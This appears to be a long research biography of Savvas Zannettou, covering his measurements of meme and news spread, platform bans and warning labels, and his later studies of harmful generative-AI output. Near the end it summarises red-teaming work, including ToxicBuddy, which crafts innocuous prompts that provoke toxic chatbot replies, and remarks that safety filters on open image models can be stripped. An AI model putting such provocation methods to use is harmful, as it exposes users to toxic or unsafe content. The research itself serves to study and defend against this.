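# Savvas Zannettou: career and research from Cyprus University of Technology to TU Delft

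## Cyprus, 2014 to 2019: training and doctoral research on how news and memes spread

Savvas Zannettou is a computer scientist who measures harm on online platforms: false news, hateful memes, failures of moderation, and the harmful output of generative AI. He is an assistant professor at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. His TU Delft staff profile, *Dr. S. (Savvas) Zannettou*, lists him as a core member of the iDRAMA Lab (International Data-driven Research for Advanced Modeling and Analysis Lab), a group of researchers at several universities who study online harm.

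Zannettou earned a BSc in computer engineering from Cyprus University of Technology in 2014 and an MSc there in 2016, according to *Savvas Zannettou*, a short biography published by Hacking Distributed during his doctoral years. He started out in computer networking, and in 2014 he interned for six months at NEC Labs Europe, where he worked on software-defined networks, in which a central program controls how switches forward traffic. As a doctoral student he also interned at the research arm of the telecoms company Telefónica.

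Zannettou's networking work received a small acknowledgement in 2019, when SIGCOMM, a professional society for computer networking, gave its Networking Systems Award to the Linux version of Multipath TCP. This software lets one internet connection use several routes at once, so that a phone can switch quickly from Wi-Fi to the mobile network. The citation credits Christoph Paasch, Sébastien Barré and Gregory Detal as the main developers, and lists Zannettou among dozens of other people whose code appears in the change logs. It does not describe what he wrote.

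Zannettou's doctoral supervisor in Limassol was Michael Sirivianos, then an assistant professor and now, according to Cyprus University of Technology's *Michael Sirivianos*, dean of the engineering faculty. In his thesis, *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities*, Zannettou (2019) also thanks three iDRAMA Lab researchers. He calls Jeremy Blackburn, then at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, his "de facto co-advisor". He calls Emiliano De Cristofaro of University College London and Gianluca Stringhini, who moved from the same college to Boston University, his "second advisors". All four co-wrote the two studies at the centre of the thesis. The thesis is dated October 2019, but TU Delft dates the doctorate to 2020, presumably the year of the formal award.

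### Who copied whom?

People carry links and pictures from one site to another and rarely mention where they found them, so a researcher can see only when each post was made. Press reports around the 2016 US election suggested that false stories often began in fringe communities and then spread to the big platforms. A fringe community is a small, loosely moderated forum, and the usual example is /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous image forum 4chan. Most earlier researchers had studied one platform at a time, so they could not check this. In his thesis, Zannettou asked how to tell whether one web community influences another, and by how much.

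Looking up which site posted a link first does not get very far. If a link appears on /pol/ and then in one tweet three weeks later, the order means little. Ten tweets within the hour would mean more, unless Twitter users post that link ten times an hour anyway. A Hawkes process takes both the delay and the usual rate into account. It is a statistical model in which each event raises the chance of later events, and Zannettou writes it in essentially this form (here with simpler symbols and two of his equations merged):

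$$r_k(t) = b_k + \sum_{j}\sum_{u<t} n_j(u)\, w_{jk}\, g_{jk}(t-u)$$

The left side is the rate at which community $k$ posts a given link or meme in minute $t$. The background rate, $b_k$, covers posts that would appear even if nobody in the model had posted before. The double sum adds a contribution from every earlier post in each community $j$, including $k$ itself, since a post can lead to more posts in the same community, as when people retweet. In this sum, $n_j(u)$ is the number of posts that community $j$ made in the earlier minute $u$. The weight $w_{jk}$ is the average number of extra posts that one post in $j$ causes in $k$, and $g_{jk}$ spreads those extra posts over the following minutes, typically with most of them soon after the original.

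The fitting procedure estimates the background rates and weights that best account for the recorded times. Zannettou cut off each post's effect after 12 hours, and cutoffs of 6, 24 and 48 hours gave similar results.

In his thesis, Zannettou uses the weights to calculate both a site's total influence on another site, which he calls "influence", and its influence per post, which he calls "efficiency". For example, suppose forum A posts 1,000 memes, forum B posts 50, and a third site, C, posts 200. If the weight from A to C is 0.02 and the weight from B to C is 0.2, then A accounts for 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 of C's posts, or 10%, and B accounts for 50 × 0.2 = 10, or 5%. A therefore has twice as much total influence as B, although B has ten times as much influence per post.

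### News links

Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues first applied the model to news in *The Web Centipede*, which they presented at the 2017 Internet Measurement Conference (IMC). They listed 99 news sites and classed 45 as mainstream and 54 as "alternative", a group that included Breitbart, Infowars and the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. They gathered posts from 30 June 2016 to 28 February 2017 that linked to any of these sites: 487,000 tweets from Twitter's 1% public sample, 1.8 million posts and comments on Reddit, and 97,000 posts on 4chan.

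The order in which links appeared gave little support, on its own, to the fringe theory. Among alternative-news links that reached all three platforms, the most common route was from Reddit to Twitter to 4chan, and only about 12% appeared first on /pol/.

The Hawkes analysis covered eight communities: Twitter, /pol/ and six subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), including The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. The team fitted a separate model to each of the 7,725 links that had appeared on Twitter, on /pol/ and in at least one of the six subreddits. Twitter was the largest outside source for most of the other communities. The_Donald accounted for 2.72% of the alternative-news links on Twitter, and /pol/ for 1.96%. The_Donald's share roughly matches a hand calculation: its 7,797 alternative-news posts in the model, multiplied by a mean weight of 0.0797 towards Twitter, give about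 621 tweets out of 23,172, or 2.7%.

Zannettou and colleagues conclude that, given Twitter's size, the impact of the fringe communities The_Donald and /pol/ "cannot be overstated". That is slightly too strong, because the percentages cover only links that had spread to all three platforms, and 82% of alternative links and 89% of mainstream ones never left the platform where they appeared. The two communities also account for a larger share of mainstream-news links on Twitter (about 6%) than of alternative ones (4.7%), which is unexpected if they mainly channel alternative news. They are, however, the two largest outside sources of alternative news on Twitter, while the largest for mainstream news is the general politics subreddit, with 4.29%.

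Each model was also fitted to little data. The 7,725 links had about 155,000 posts between them, or about 20 per link, and the procedure had to estimate 64 weights from those 20 posts. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with assumptions about plausible weights and updates them using the data, but 20 posts cannot change them much. The published mean weights from one community to another all lie between 0.044 and 0.080, which is roughly what one would expect if the starting assumptions had strongly influenced the results. In that case, the percentages mostly reflect how much each community posts.

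The Twitter collection had also failed on 76 of the 244 days, including election day. The gaps affected 37% of the links. The team dropped the 895 with the shortest lifespans, for which a missing day matters most, and kept the others.

### Memes

A study of links misses content shared as images, and Zannettou and colleagues pointed out that much content may leave 4chan as screenshots. For their next study, *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) collected 160 million images from 2.6 billion posts made on Twitter, Reddit, /pol/ and Gab between July 2016 and July 2017. Gab is a social network that opened in August 2016 and welcomed users banned from other platforms. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at IMC 2018.

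People crop, recolour and caption meme images as they share them, so a search for identical files would miss most versions of a meme. The team therefore computed a 64-bit perceptual hash for each image, a short code that is similar for images that look alike. They counted two images as a match if their codes differed by no more than eight bits. The paper prints the codes of some variants of Smug Frog, a smirking cartoon related to Pepe the Frog, and two of these codes differ by six bits.

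They next sorted the images from /pol/, The_Donald and Gab into clusters with the DBSCAN algorithm, which forms a group wherever enough images lie within eight bits of one another and leaves out the rest. It left out between 63% and 69% of the images in each community, probably because most of these were one-off pictures, not memes. The remaining 2.1 million images formed 63,900 clusters.

To name the clusters, the team used Know Your Meme, a user-written online encyclopedia of memes. They downloaded 15,600 entries with 707,000 images and used a classifier to remove screenshots of social media posts. They then compared the most typical image of each cluster with the remaining Know Your Meme images. About 12,600 clusters had a match. Three authors checked 200 of these by hand and judged 89% of the labels correct. The team first searched Twitter and the rest of Reddit at this stage, looking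 for images that matched the named clusters.

For the last step, influence estimation, they fitted a Hawkes model to each named cluster. They improved on the 2017 method, which followed influence across only one hop, by trying to trace each post to its root. Suppose that when a meme appears on Twitter, the background rate makes up 60% of the current rate, an earlier /pol/ post 30% and an earlier Reddit post 10%. The method splits responsibility for the tweet in those proportions. If the Reddit post was itself half due to /pol/, half of Reddit's 10% also goes to /pol/, bringing its total to 35%.

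The results look much like the invented example of forums A and B:

| Community | Meme posts in the model | Posts caused elsewhere, per 100 meme posts |
|---|---|---|
| /pol/ | 1,574,045 | 4.4 |
| Twitter | 865,885 | 5.0 |
| Reddit without The_Donald | 581,803 | 12.3 |
| The_Donald | 81,924 | 46.1 |
| Gab | 44,918 | 9.1 |

Multiplying the columns gives about 69,000 posts elsewhere attributable to /pol/ and 38,000 to The_Donald. So /pol/ had nearly twice the total influence, and The_Donald had about ten times the influence per post. The paper's text gives 4.03 for /pol/ where its table gives 4.38, but the ranking is the same with either figure. Among outside sources, /pol/ had the most influence on Reddit, The_Donald and Gab, while Reddit influenced Twitter more than /pol/ did.

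How memes spread also depended on their content. The model attributed 6.3% of political meme posts on Twitter to /pol/, against 2.5% of non-political ones. Racist memes were common on /pol/, where the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature, made up 3.8% of all meme posts. But they spread less than other memes from The_Donald, where every 100 racist meme posts led to 23 posts elsewhere, compared with 46 for every 100 non-racist ones. Hateful memes became a theme of Zannettou's later work.

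Zannettou and colleagues interpret the low figure for /pol/ as a kind of natural selection, in which users produce a "staggering number" of memes and only the best spread beyond /pol/. The numbers would also fit a simpler explanation, that /pol/ users keep posting the same reaction images to each other, and the model can't be used to distinguish between the two.

The choice of starting point matters more, because every cluster began with images from /pol/, The_Donald or Gab. A meme that circulated on Twitter without appearing on any of the three is missing from the data. The share of Twitter's memes that the model attributes to /pol/ is therefore a share only of the memes that fringe communities also posted. The authors say they wanted to study fringe influence and left memes more broadly for later work.

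Morina and Bernstein (2022) took up that wider question in *A Web-Scale Analysis of the Community Origins of Image Memes*. They crawled the public English-language web for communities that mainly post memes, then tracked 906,481 meme images for a month, counting only new memes. Memes that originated in the most central 10% of communities, ranked by the pattern of links between sites, accounted for 62% of the spread they observed. This is hard to reconcile with the view that fringe communities are the main source of internet culture, but it does not refute the 2018 paper, which never measured the whole web. Morina and Bernstein treated a meme's first public posting as its origin, so their study traces where memes start and provides little evidence about who influenced whom.

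### State-sponsored trolls

The thesis then applies the same model to state-sponsored trolls, people whom governments pay to run fake personas online. Zannettou studied accounts that Twitter and Reddit had identified as Russian or Iranian and followed the links they shared, about 48,500 for the Russian accounts and 4,700 for the Iranian ones. The words closest in use to "maga", Trump's campaign slogan, were supportive in Russian tweets, such as "votetrump", and hostile in Iranian tweets, such as "impeachtrump". Both groups changed their targets over the years. Zannettou found that the trolls were particularly influential in spreading news on Twitter and Reddit. One of the papers behind this chapter, *Disinformation Warfare*, won a Best Paper Award in the companion proceedings of the 2019 World Wide Web Conference.

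### Timing and cause

All these influence figures are based on the times of posts. Such data can show that activity in one community tends to precede activity in another more often than steady background rates would predict. Showing that one caused the other also requires ruling out a common cause. Zannettou acknowledges in the thesis that "we do not actually know where someone saw something", but argues that the background rates account for outside sources such as Facebook, so the rest can be attributed to the communities in the model.

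This works for a steady outside source but not a sudden one, because $b_k$ has no $t$ in the formula, so the background rate for any given meme stays the same from the first post to the last. Suppose a television channel shows an embarrassing clip of a candidate at noon. Users of /pol/ post a still from it by 12.05, and Twitter users who saw the same broadcast and never open 4chan post it by 12.40. Only the sum over earlier posts can rise temporarily, so the model will tend to attribute the tweets to /pol/. A hundred clips like this would produce a seemingly reliable weight from /pol/ to Twitter even if nobody had copied anything, and more data would only make the wrong number more precise.

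The bias favours whichever community reacts fastest, and such shocks were common in this period. Zannettou and colleagues found that political memes peaked on Reddit and /pol/ around the 2016 election and on Twitter around the second presidential debate. The team also saw only about one tweet in a hundred. If a /pol/ user and a Reddit user both copied a picture from a tweet outside the sample, the model could wrongly identify one as the other's source.

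This probably weakens some findings more than others. Users of /pol/ and The_Donald followed the same campaign, so shared news alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold gap in influence per post. The claim that /pol/ was responsible for a particular percentage of what appeared on Twitter is much less secure.

Statisticians have since worked on the problem directly. In *Common Drivers in Sparsely Interacting Hawkes Processes*, Fuchs-Kreiss, Mammen and Polonik (2025) use a Twitter-like network as their main example and argue that one can infer influence from timing only after controlling for events to which both users react. Their model replaces the constant background rate with one that varies with recorded outside conditions, such as the local time of day or the appearance of articles in other media. *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (2025)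 gives conditions under which an analyst can infer unrecorded common causes from their effects on the visible processes. The first approach looks easier to try on the 2016 data, since television schedules and the publication times of news articles are mostly still on record.

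## The Max Planck Institute from December 2019: what happens when platforms ban or label

In December 2019 Zannettou became a postdoctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany, according to IMDEA Networks, a Madrid research institute that hosted a talk by him. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* lists him in the Internet Architecture department, which the network researcher Anja Feldmann directs. TU Delft mentions the post but gives no dates. He still used the institute's address on a paper accepted in 2021, and by July 2022 he was applying for Dutch grants as a tenure-track researcher, so he moved to Delft sometime between the two.

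He studied messaging apps with Feldmann. One project, led by Mohamad Hoseini, covered more than 130 million messages from 9,000 Telegram channels and groups, and continued after Zannettou left for Delft. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Online content moderation* reports that 6% of users accounted for 90% of the forwarded messages, which came mostly from channels and went mostly to groups. Zannettou also studied TikTok with Krishna Gummadi of the neighbouring Max Planck Institute for Software Systems.

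Zannettou also continued to work with the iDRAMA Lab. In TrollMagnifier, a project led by Mohammad Hammas Saeed, the team trained a program on 335 accounts that Reddit had identified as Russian trolls, then used it to flag 1,248 others that behaved similarly. About 66% of these showed some further sign of manipulation, such as a later suspension by Reddit or a creation date shared with a known troll. The remaining accounts, roughly 420, showed no such sign, so a platform would need to check the list before banning anyone on it.

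Some honours from this period were for work he had begun in Cyprus. TU Delft lists an honourable mention, a prize for papers ranked just below the best one, at the 2020 International Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM), but does not name the paper. It could be *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (Zannettou, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2018) or *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, a study of disturbing videos aimed at toddlers, whose first author was Kostantinos Papadamou. iDrama Lab's *Publications* lists both as "best paper runner-up". Papadamou's page at Cyprus University of Technology lists the YouTube paper's award as "Honorable mention (top 8)", and Georgia Tech's *Research Conference Shows Social Challenges are Manifested, Magnified, and Mitigated Online* confirms that eight papers received honourable mentions that year. Most likely both papers received one,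 though the evidence is better for the YouTube paper. ICWSM also gave Zannettou Best Reviewer Awards in 2020 and 2021 and named him among its best senior programme committee members in 2022 and 2023.

### Banning a community

At the Max Planck Institute, Zannettou studied two kinds of platform moderation. Hard moderation removes content, accounts or whole communities, while soft moderation leaves content up and adds a warning label.

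Earlier researchers had found that after Reddit banned several hateful forums in 2015, the members who stayed on Reddit used much less hate speech. They had not established what happened to those who went elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that moved to their own websites. Zannettou was the third of seven authors, and the paper received an honourable mention at CSCW 2021, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work.

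The first community was The_Donald, the pro-Trump subreddit from the studies of news and memes. Reddit quarantined it in June 2019, which hid it from search results and put a warning page in front of it. The moderators then built a backup site, thedonald.win. On 26 February 2020 Reddit stopped most members from posting, and they moved there. Reddit did not formally ban the subreddit until June, so the study counts from the February restriction. The second community was r/Incels, a forum for "involuntary celibates", men who believe their looks condemn them to loneliness. Reddit banned it in November 2017, and a core member set up incels.co.

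The team collected all posts from 120 days before each intervention and 120 days after, more than six million in total. They then fitted a regression discontinuity model, which tests whether a trend jumps at a known date:

$$y_t = \alpha_0 + \beta_0 t + \alpha i_t + \beta i_t t$$

$y_t$ is a daily figure, such as the number of posts, and $t$ is the number of days from the intervention. The variable $i_t$ is 0 before the intervention and 1 after it. $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ describe a straight line through the earlier period, $\alpha$ is the size of the jump at the intervention, and $\beta$ is the change in slope. The team left out the 15 days on either side of the intervention, when people were still arriving and many were picking new usernames.

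Adding the jump to the starting level gives the model's estimates for the day of the intervention, with and without the move:

| Daily figure | The_Donald, without and with the move | Incels, without and with the move |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 215, 137 | 225, 10 |
| Active users | 7,590, 2,820 | 960, 180 |
| Posts | 26,650, 12,230 | 4,840, 2,190 |

Posting in both communities fell by more than half, and the number of active users fell even further. Incels, which had been growing fast, almost stopped attracting newcomers. Posting on thedonald.win later rose again, but the upward trend disappeared when the team excluded the weeks after the killing of George Floyd on 25 May 2020.

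The remaining users posted more, by about one post per active user per day on The_Donald's new site and seven on the Incels site. This could mean that the ban had motivated them, or that only the most committed members had moved. To find out, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched identical usernames across the old and new sites, which gave them 8,651 people from The_Donald and 286 from Incels. These people had been unusually active on Reddit (in The_Donald's case, 127 posts each over the 120 days, against 37 for all users). After the move they typically posted less, at around 57% of their earlier rate for The_Donald and 69% for Incels. Posts per user therefore rose because the people who moved were already more active than the rest.

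The authors add that the busiest quarter of matched users cut back most, to about a quarter of their former posting, and take this as reassurance that the ban did not inflame a dedicated core. This argument is weaker, because the people who post most in one period will usually post less in the next, with or without a ban, since some of them were having an unusually busy few months. The least active quarter of The_Donald's members roughly doubled their posting, which fits the same explanation.

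### Did the members become more extreme?

For each community, three of the authors compiled a list of words for its "objects of fixation", such as "leftist" for The_Donald and "feminism" for Incels. They then used Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1, to find what share of the posts containing those words scored above 0.8. They also counted words for negative emotions and hostility, and pronouns such as "we" and "they", which may show how strongly members identify with their own group.

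On The_Donald's new site, the share of toxic posts rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of the earlier average, which implies a rise from about 2% to 3%. Use of "we" rose by a third, while use of "they" fell by 18% at first and then climbed. Toxicity declined after the jump, but so slowly that undoing it would have taken about 150 days, longer than the study lasted. Toxicity also rose by about a third among matched users, the same people before and after the move. That figure covers only those with at least one toxic post in both periods, so it leaves out anyone who started or stopped writing toxic posts.

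For Incels, the team found no significant change in toxicity or pronoun use across the whole community, but matched Incels used about 10% more hostile words. The study had only 286 matched Incels, so it could easily have missed other changes of moderate size.

The paper treats these measures as warning signs of radicalisation, but word counts are weak evidence of that. It also suggests a simpler explanation, that toxicity rose because Reddit's moderation no longer applied. Without it, users may have been posting views they already held.

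Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe a possible trade-off, in which a ban may leave a smaller but more extreme community outside the platform's control. They say they can't tell whether halving the posts is worth making each user 10% more toxic. For The_Donald, the change in the number of toxic posts can be roughly estimated from their figures. Posts fell to 46% of their former level and the toxic share rose to 142% of its former level, and 0.46 × 1.42 is about 0.65. The number of toxic posts about the community's usual targets therefore fell by about a third at the time of the move, and probably by more, since the words on the list also became rarer. This makes a fairly good case for a ban if a platform wants less toxic material in total, but it is less reassuring if the platform fears violence from a few committed members, because neither posting volume nor toxicity scores measure that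 risk.

The drop in activity is also partly due to following only one destination per community. After the Incels ban, another subreddit, r/Braincels, reportedly became popular until Reddit banned it too, and members of either group could have gone to Gab or 4chan. Both moves also had organised leaders, so a ban that scatters people could have different results. The authors advise platforms to act early, before a community has enough members to fill its own site. This is sensible because few newcomers arrived after the moves, but they did not compare early bans with late ones.

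### Labelling a tweet

Twitter began labelling misleading posts in 2020, and most earlier research on such labels relied on surveys and artificial experiments. *I Won the Election!* (Zannettou, 2021) examined how Twitter used the labels in practice. Its title quotes a tweet by Donald Trump that Twitter had labelled. Zannettou was the sole author, which is rare among his papers.

Zannettou collected 79 million tweets that 168,126 verified accounts had posted in 2020. He found 2,244 tweets with labels, from 853 users, plus about 16,800 tweets that quoted another tweet, with a label on one or both. He gathered the data in December and could retrieve only recent tweets, so 96% of this material dates from November and December, and the study is in effect about the aftermath of one election. The most common label, "This claim about election fraud is disputed", made up 58% of the total.

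Republicans posted 73% of the labelled tweets and Democrats 12%. By number of accounts the gap is smaller, 47% against 26%, because a few people collected many labels. Trump's personal account and his campaign's account together received 19% of them. Zannettou inferred party from the accounts that each user followed, and a check of 200 users by hand showed that the method was right about 80% of the time. (It classed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk as neutral.)

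Zannettou thinks Republicans probably shared more questionable claims in those weeks. This is plausible, since their candidate was disputing the result, but the labelled tweets alone can't rule out bias by Twitter without a count of the equally false tweets from each side that went unlabelled. He also found plenty of inconsistency in the labelling. Twitter labelled an English tweet but not a French one making the same claim, and it seems to have put a Covid-19 label on one tweet only because it contained the words "oxygen" and "frequency".

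To measure engagement, he compared labelled tweets with other tweets by the same user, for the 115 users who had at least three labelled tweets. The median of the users' average likes was 10,304 for labelled tweets and 3,834 for the rest. Labelled tweets also tended to get more retweets, replies and quotes. Depending on the measure, between 65% and 79% of users got more engagement on their labelled tweets than on their others.

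The higher engagement on labelled tweets does not show that labels backfire by drawing attention to what they warn about, because Twitter gave priority to tweets that were already spreading. Suppose a politician's tweets usually get 4,000 likes, and a claim of a stolen election would get 15,000 without a label. If Twitter labels the claim because it is popular, and the label holds it to 10,000, the tweet still gets two and a half times the usual number even though the label worked. Zannettou could not compare engagement before and after labelling because he did not know when Twitter had added each label. He says this clearly in the paper, but the institute left out the caveat when it reported the higher engagement in its summary of his work.

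Users who engaged with a labelled tweet didn't necessarily agree with it, either. Zannettou read 150 randomly chosen tweets that quoted a labelled one. In 37, the user mocked the author or the claim or expressed an emotion about it. In 19 the user debunked the claim, and in only 6 did the user support it. One of the 37 responded to Trump's victory tweet with "I WON THE NOBEL PRIZE!"

A later study with Gummadi, led by Chen Ling, examined TikTok's labels on 41,000 videos with Covid-related hashtags. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, 99% of the videos tagged #coronavirus had a label, which suggests that TikTok applied labels based on the hashtag, not the content. The team closely examined a sample of 222 videos and found that 37% were harmless but had a label, while 8% were harmful or misleading and had none.

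### Open data, and its loss

Both moderation studies depended on Pushshift, a service that had copied Reddit's public posts since 2015. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) described the archive, which went back to Reddit's beginnings and came with monthly downloads and search tools. Zannettou also co-wrote papers releasing a Pushshift collection from Telegram, three and a half years of posts from /pol/, and a large dataset from Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters.

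These archives saved researchers months of collecting and preserved material that would otherwise have been lost. When Reddit bans a community, it removes all the old posts, so anyone who starts studying the ban afterwards needs an archived copy to compare activity before and after. The migration study used Pushshift for this purpose, and used each subreddit's full history to identify which usernames were new.

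The same feature raises a privacy objection. People who post in public have not necessarily agreed to a permanent, searchable record, and someone who deletes an embarrassing post can't recall the copies. Matching usernames across sites also links posts that a person may have wanted to keep separate. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reply that they used only public posts, contacted nobody and did not try to learn who the users were. They released their calculated scores without usernames or text, and argue that identifying someone from these is harder than crawling the sites. This is a reasonable defence of their own release, but it does not cover an archive that contains the posts themselves.

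For the warning label study, Zannettou published only tweet IDs and the matching labels. Other researchers had to download the text from Twitter and could not retrieve tweets that users had deleted. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data interface, which made the ID lists very hard for most academics to use. Reddit cut off Pushshift the same year and later readmitted it only as a tool for Reddit's moderators. Repeating either study on recent posts would now be much harder. In his later work on TikTok, Zannettou turned to data donation, in which users request their own records from a platform and give them to researchers.

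## Harmful output from generative AI: studies with Michael Backes and Yang Zhang

In his doctoral and Max Planck years, Zannettou mostly studied harmful material made by people. From 2022 he also published on harmful material produced by AI models, mainly with Michael Backes and Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, the city where he had been a postdoctoral researcher. According to the computer science bibliography dblp, his first paper with Zhang was a 2020 study of anti-Chinese hate speech early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

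CISPA researchers led the new papers. Wai Man Si led a study of chatbots, Yiting Qu two studies of images, Xinyue Shen one of AI-written hate speech, and Xinlei He one on detecting toxic text. Koltermann (2023) reported in *AI image generators as drivers of unsafe images?*, an article for CISPA, that Qu was a doctoral student on Zhang's team. HKUST(GZ), a university in Guangzhou, has since listed Xinlei He as an assistant professor.

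### Toxic chatbots

In the first of these papers, *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) took posts from /pol/ and four subreddits, material Zannettou already knew well, and sent them to two public chatbots, BlenderBot and TwitterBot, as if each post were one side of a conversation. They scored every post and reply with Perspective, the Google tool also used in the study of banned communities, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

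BlenderBot gave toxic replies to about 7% of the harmless posts from /pol/, and TwitterBot did so for about 4%. (The paper gives 5.21% and 2.68%, but those are shares of all exchanges, including those that began with a toxic post.) For harmless Reddit posts, the rate was between 0.5% and 1.7%. "Harmless" means only that Perspective gave the post a low toxicity score. Some of the harmless /pol/ posts that drew toxic replies were about Jews or Israel, so Perspective may have missed hostility that the chatbots responded to.

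The team also built ToxicBuddy, a program that writes harmless-looking prompts likely to provoke toxic replies. Between 3% and 8% of its prompts drew toxic replies from three chatbots that the team had not used to build it. A safety filter cut this to between 0.5% and 4%, but made the chatbots much less useful. The paper received an honourable mention at CCS 2022, a leading computer security conference. The rates are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have long since replaced these chatbots and the BlenderBot version in the main test was tiny by later standards.

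### Unsafe images on request

The group next studied text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts. Qu, Shen, Xinlei He, Backes, Zannettou and Zhang wrote *Unsafe Diffusion*, presented at CCS 2023. Zannettou was the only author from outside CISPA, and he credited Qu, Shen and He with doing most of the work.

Researchers had no agreed definition of an unsafe image, so the team derived one from the images a model produced. Qu told Koltermann that they generated thousands of images with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, and grouped them by meaning. The five main groups of unsafe images were sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. This keeps the definition close to what people might encounter, but the political category is debatable. Many people would not class a satirical picture of a politician with gore, and every total in the study includes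 political images.

The team then wrote or collected four sets of prompts. The first contained 500 toxic 4chan posts phrased like picture captions. The second came from Lexica, a website where people share AI-generated images, and the third was synthetic, built from templates. The fourth, meant to be harmless, used captions of everyday objects from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs. The team gave all four sets to Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion, DALL·E mini and an open-source replica of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which produced 17,000 images. To sort these images, they trained a safety classifier, a program that decides whether a text or image is harmful.

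Qu's summary for general readers, *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models* (2023), reports that 14.56% of the images from four models were unsafe. Stable Diffusion had the highest share, 18.92%, and the DALL·E 2 replica had the lowest, 7.16%. Between 15.83% and 50.56% of the images from harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 0.5% of those from harmless prompts.

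The 14.56% figure averages results from three sets of prompts chosen to elicit unsafe images and one chosen to avoid them, so it depends on that mix and does not reflect ordinary use. The comparison between the four models is more reliable because they all received the same prompts. The 0.5% figure is closest to everyday use, and at that rate a large service would produce 5,000 unsafe images from a million innocent requests. But it is also the least certain number in the study, because a classifier that wrongly flags one safe image in 200 would give the same result if every image were safe.

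The team also tested whether Stable Diffusion could mass-produce hateful memes. People often make a meme to attack someone by taking a known hateful image, such as a racist version of Pepe the Frog, and merging it by hand with a picture of the target. Qu and her co-authors collected such variants from the web and tried to make equivalents using Stable Diffusion with three existing image-editing methods. With the best method, 24% of the results were good enough to use against the target. A person would still have to pick out the usable images, but that takes far less time and skill than making each one by hand.

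They proposed three safeguards, one for each stage at which a developer or platform can act:

- Before training, developers should remove unsafe images from the training data, which Qu considers the main source of the problem.
- When a user enters a prompt, the service should block unsafe keywords.
- After an image exists, a classifier should catch it, so that the service can withhold it or a platform can delete it.

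The second and third safeguards, the keyword list and the filter, work best on a service that runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. That leaves only the cleaning of the training data and any checks a platform makes when someone uploads the output.

Developers have since replaced all four models, but later tests of open models do not suggest that the problem has gone away. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) compared versions of Stable Diffusion on harmful prompts. On average, only 35.5% of images passed every filter as safe, although the newest version, Stable Diffusion 3, did best. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested five open models with ordinary news captions rewritten as unsafe requests. People rated 1,500 of the images and judged 89.2% harmful for prompts about gore, 47.6% for sexual prompts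 and 43.6% for prompts about stereotypes.

These percentages can't be compared with the 2023 ones to show a trend, because the prompts and the method of judging were different. In the 2026 test, every model readily produced violent and stereotyped images, while sexual images came more easily from versions that users had modified to remove restrictions. This is what one would expect if developers had built their filters mainly to block nudity. Stable Diffusion's original filter, for example, checked for 20 concepts, such as "nude" and "porn". *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a study of a newer type of image generator, reuses the 4chan prompts from 2023.

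### Checking the image classifiers

Developers need safety classifiers to find unsafe pictures among billions of training images, and platforms need them to catch unsafe pictures that users upload. From 2023, the group therefore put much of its effort into these classifiers.

*You Only Prompt Once* (2023), by Xinlei He, Zannettou, Yun Shen and Zhang, tested prompt tuning as a way to adapt language models for work on toxic text. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short string of numbers placed in front of each input. The researchers used it to decide whether a text is toxic, to mark the toxic words and to rewrite the text without them. It performed well even with models small enough for a modest research budget, and larger models generally did better.

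In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing image classifiers, many of them trained on real-world images, could handle AI-generated ones. They searched for potentially unsafe images in LAION-5B (billions of images from web pages) and Lexica. Three authors then labelled the images using 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy, including violence, hate, self-harm and spam. This left 10,146 images with clear labels, 4,048 of them unsafe. The labellers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the classifiers' apparent errors may be on images that people would also label differently.

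The team scored eight classifiers with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is precision, the share of flagged images that really are unsafe, and $R$ is recall, the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. These are some of the results:

| Classifier | Training images | Category | Real-world images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Real | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
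| NudeNet | Real | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Q16 | Real | Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Q16 | Real | Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| Q16 | Real | Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-generated | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | Not specified | All | 0.712 | 0.707 |

NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, both trained on real images, did worse on AI-generated ones, while MultiHeaded, trained on AI-generated images, did better on them. Q16 fits this pattern less well, because it was also trained on real images but did much better on shocking content when the images were AI-generated. GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can interpret images, did about equally well on real and AI-generated images.

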